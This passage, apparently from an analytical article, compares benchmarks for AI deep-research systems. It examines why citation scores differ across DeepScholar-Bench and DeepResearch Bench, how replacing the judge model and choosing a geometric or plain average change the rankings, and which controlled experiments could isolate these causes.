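The two benchmarks rank the systems' content in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.89, although experts shaped one set of criteria and a language model wrote the other. The correlation for citation support is only 0.55, and it drops to about 0.2 without Sonar Reasoning Pro. Both benchmarks score Sonar Reasoning Pro poorly on citations, but they rank the other five systems differently.

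Other systems also scored low on DeepScholar-Bench, so a fault in one version of OpenAI's product is unlikely to be the main reason for its citation precision of 0.399. That score was the median among the nine systems Patel and colleagues tested besides their own pipeline. Two other models also scored much lower on DeepScholar-Bench than on DeepResearch Bench. GPT-4.1 with search fell from 87.8% to 49.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search fell from 81.8% to 41.5%. These comparisons are imperfect because Patel and colleagues replaced the models' built-in search with their own search agent. But all three systems' scores fell by roughly half, which suggests a shared cause.

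The requirement for a good citation doesn't seem to be the cause, because DeepScholar-Bench's lenient rule should raise scores, at least if the judge receives separate claims instead of whole sentences.

Restricting the search to arXiv is a more plausible cause, but DeepScholar-ref had its best citation precision with arXiv's search. With Llama 4 as the model, precision was 0.674 with arXiv, 0.442 with Tavily and 0.223 with Parallel. The restriction could still affect a system designed to browse the open web differently, and Patel and colleagues did not run OpenAI's system without it.

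The change in OpenAI's scores can't come entirely from grading, because the reports also differed. Rao and colleagues counted about 41 links per OpenAI report in DeepResearch Bench, while OpenAI's reports in DeepScholar-Bench averaged six inline citations. Unless the grading program missed many citations, the system cited much less when it had to write a related-work section from arXiv papers, or when it ran through the API.

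The text that the judge reads could also lower the score. If OpenAI's system takes a fact from the body of a paper and the judge sees only a short snippet, a sound citation fails, as probably happened to the human-written sections. DeepScholar-ref reached 0.788 with GPT-4.1 under the same judge, so the test doesn't force scores down. But that pipeline writes its report from the same text the judge reads, which gives it an advantage over a system that also draws on other material.

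A fault specific to OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause, as does the unit of judgment. The effects of the search restriction, the kind of task and the text given to the judge can't be separated, because DeepScholar-Bench differs from the other two benchmarks in all three.

Content scores are similarly hard to compare for Perplexity Deep Research, which ranked well behind OpenAI and Gemini in both 2025 benchmarks but first in *DRACO* in 2026. By then, the product was using a different language model, and *DRACO* set different tasks. The product has probably improved, but comparing its ranks across these benchmarks can't show by how much.

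### Different checks on the same reports

The clearest evidence about grading comes from applying two methods to the same reports, as Rao and colleagues did when they tested the links in stored DeepResearch Bench reports. Gemini Deep Research scored higher than OpenAI on citation accuracy, 81.4% to 78.0%, but 18.5% of Gemini's links were dead, compared with 10.1% of OpenAI's. Both checks covered the same systems, tasks and reports, so the reversal must come from what each check counts or from pages that disappeared between the checks.

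Both results can be right if the support check skips pages that don't load. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that the check did miss some dead links. The model's citation accuracy was 93.7%, but Rao and colleagues found that 8.5% of its links were dead. If every dead link had counted as a failed citation, accuracy could have been at most about 91.5%. The comparison is approximate because citation accuracy is measured per statement and the dead-link rate per link, and some pages may have gone offline after the first test.

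A new judge can also change scores when the reports stay the same. Google announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge for DeepResearch Bench, on June 17, 2026. In May, Du and colleagues tested three replacements on 200 reports that people had already graded, and chose GPT-5.5:

| Judge | Agreement with people on pairs of reports | Correlation with people on system averages |
|---|---|---|
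| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 test) | 71.3% | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 0.897 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 0.901 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.0% | 0.868 |

GPT-5.5 agrees with people slightly more often on individual pairs, but its average scores for whole systems follow theirs less closely. Those averages cover only four systems, so one unusual score could account for the drop. Du and colleagues also changed how their program cleans the reports before grading, which may have affected the comparison.

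They report that all three candidates beat the rate at which people agree with one another, 68.8%, by 1.3 to 3 points. But those margins compare the human rate with an overall score that averages four measures, including the correlation in the last column. The human rate measures agreement on pairs of reports, and on that measure all three candidates still beat it, by 2.2 to 4.2 points.

Du and colleagues sensibly keep separate leaderboards for the two judges, since a report score of 48 under Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't the same result as 48 under GPT-5.5. Nobody can reproduce the older scores once Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer available.

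### How the averaging rule changes the winner

Patel and colleagues combine their seven metrics with a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root. It puts OpenAI Deep Research first, at 0.309, ahead of DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and o3, at 0.285. A plain average of the same scores reverses the order:

| Metric | OpenAI Deep Research | DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, o3) | OpenAI's score ÷ DeepScholar-ref's |
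|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.857 | 0.857 | 1.00 |
| Nugget coverage | 0.392 | 0.384 | 1.02 |
| Relevance rate | 0.629 | 0.645 | 0.98 |
| Reference coverage | 0.187 | 0.167 | 1.12 |
| Document importance | 0.124 | 0.007 | 17.7 |
| Citation precision | 0.399 | 0.824 | 0.48 |
| Claim coverage | 0.138 | 0.760 | 0.18 |
| Sum | 2.726 | 3.644 | |
| Plain average | 0.389 | 0.521 | |
| Geometric mean | 0.309 | 0.285 | |

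The geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores. DeepScholar-ref scores about 2.1 times as high as OpenAI on citation precision and 5.5 times as high on claim coverage, for a combined lead of about 11 times. OpenAI scores nearly 18 times as high on document importance, which more than cancels that lead. In a plain average, OpenAI's 0.117 lead on document importance adds only 0.017 to its score.

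OpenAI ranks first only when the geometric mean includes document importance. Without that metric, OpenAI's mean is 0.36 and DeepScholar-ref's is 0.53. Even with it, DeepScholar-ref would have tied OpenAI if its document importance had been 0.012 instead of 0.007. Document importance is also the benchmark's least stable metric. The o3 search agent's score on it rose 29-fold between the June and November sets.

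The uncertain human median in the document importance formula makes the result even more fragile. If the program divided by 647.5 citations when it should have divided by 36, OpenAI's document importance would rise to the maximum of 1 and DeepScholar-ref's to about 0.13. DeepScholar-ref would then have a slightly higher geometric mean, roughly 0.43 to OpenAI's 0.42. This estimate is rough because the maximum applies to each report separately.

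A geometric mean is useful because it stops a system from making up for a complete failure on one metric with high scores on others. ScholarQA-CS2 uses a plain average of four metrics, so a report that scored 0.9 for relevance, 0.9 for rubric coverage and zero on both citation metrics would get 0.45. Its geometric mean would be zero, which seems fairer for a research report without usable citations.

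But a geometric mean also exaggerates differences between scores close to zero. Raising document importance from 0.007 to 0.014 improves the composite by about 10%, as much as raising citation precision from 0.4 to 0.8. Most readers would care far more about the second improvement.

One compromise is to average the metrics under each of DeepScholar-Bench's three headings (synthesis, retrieval and verifiability) and then take the geometric mean of the three averages. A system that failed a whole heading would still score badly, but a single very low score would matter less. DeepScholar-ref then leads by 0.51 to 0.37.

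The effect isn't limited to these two systems. Among all 14 in the main results, OpenAI drops from first on the geometric mean to seventh on the plain average. The standings on Guestrin Lab's leaderboard of August 28, 2025 are similarly sensitive. It shows the seven metrics without a composite, so both averages below are calculated from its figures:

| System | Geometric mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
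| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.334 | 0.403 |
| Search agent (o3) | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| Search agent (Claude Opus 4) | 0.281 | 0.462 |
| Search agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.219 | 0.355 |
| Search agent (GPT-4.1) | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| Search agent (Llama 4) | 0.144 | 0.222 |

Switching from one rule to the other reverses the order of the top three and leaves the bottom three in place. OpenAI has the best sources and the Claude agent has the best citations, so choosing a rule means deciding whether sources or citations matter more.

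Patel and colleagues emphasise that no system exceeds a geometric mean of 0.31, but that limit applies to one set of test conditions. Two of the six systems exceed it on the leaderboard, and DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude also reached 0.334 when it searched with Parallel instead of arXiv.

The composite is also a poor measure of how close systems are to people. The human-written sections score 0.782, but that figure leaves out both citation metrics and includes only 0.5 for organisation, which is scored as a win rate against the human text itself. When given the human authors' important arXiv references, DeepScholar-ref scored 0.808, higher than the human-written sections, even though it covered less than half of their essential facts.

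Averaging rules matter much less when the metrics agree, as they do in DeepResearch Bench. When Du and colleagues removed all the judge's weights, its agreement with people on which of two reports was better fell only from 71.3% to 71.1%.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The simplest experiment would be to apply every benchmark's citation rules to one fixed set of reports. Du and colleagues have published the reports behind their scores, so nobody would need to run the commercial systems again. If DeepScholar-Bench's procedure gave the published OpenAI reports about 0.4 for citation support, differences in grading would explain most of the gap. A score near 0.8 would suggest that the gap comes from the task, the search restriction or the version of the system.

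The stored reports don't include the snippets that OpenAI's system read, but it could still be useful to give the same judge the abstract, a short excerpt and the full text of each source in turn. Any change in the verdicts would then come from the text the judge saw.

Other causes require new reports:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Search | arXiv only or the open web | System, task, date and grading |
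| Task | Related-work section or research question on the same topic | System, search, date and grading |
| Version | Old and new versions of the system | Tasks, search and grading |
| Judge | The grading model | Reports, instructions and source text |
| Averaging rule | The formula | All the individual scores |

Keeping the search the same is hard on the live web because pages and rankings change. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* uses a fixed collection of web documents, including relevant documents that people have verified and misleading ones that resemble them, so researchers can compare several agents with the same search tool, or several search tools with the same agent. Epoch AI describes another approach, used in FutureSearch's DeepResearchBench, which is unrelated to Du and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Its RetroSearch tool serves pages from a stored copy of the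 web, so models tested months apart can see the same material.

FutureSearch's benchmark scores answers against known results, so it doesn't grade long reports. But a related-work or rubric benchmark could use a stored collection in the same way. This design suits open systems better, because companies rarely let outsiders replace the search tool inside a commercial product.

Companies can update a product without notice, and the old version may no longer be available to retest. To compare versions, researchers could run an unchanged open system alongside the commercial one on each test date. If the open system's score also changes, the search results or the judge have probably changed.

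Changing one condition at a time may still not be enough, because the causes can interact. When Patel and colleagues replaced arXiv's search with Parallel, DeepScholar-ref's citation precision fell by 0.10 with GPT-4.1 and Claude, but by 0.45 with Llama 4. So no single correction for the search service would work for every system's score. To explain OpenAI's drop from 0.78 to 0.399, researchers would have to test its system with both kinds of search on both kinds of task, then have the same judge grade all four sets of reports.

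The averaging rule is much easier to investigate, because benchmark makers already have the individual scores. They could rank the systems under several reasonable rules and name an overall winner only if the same system comes first under all of them.
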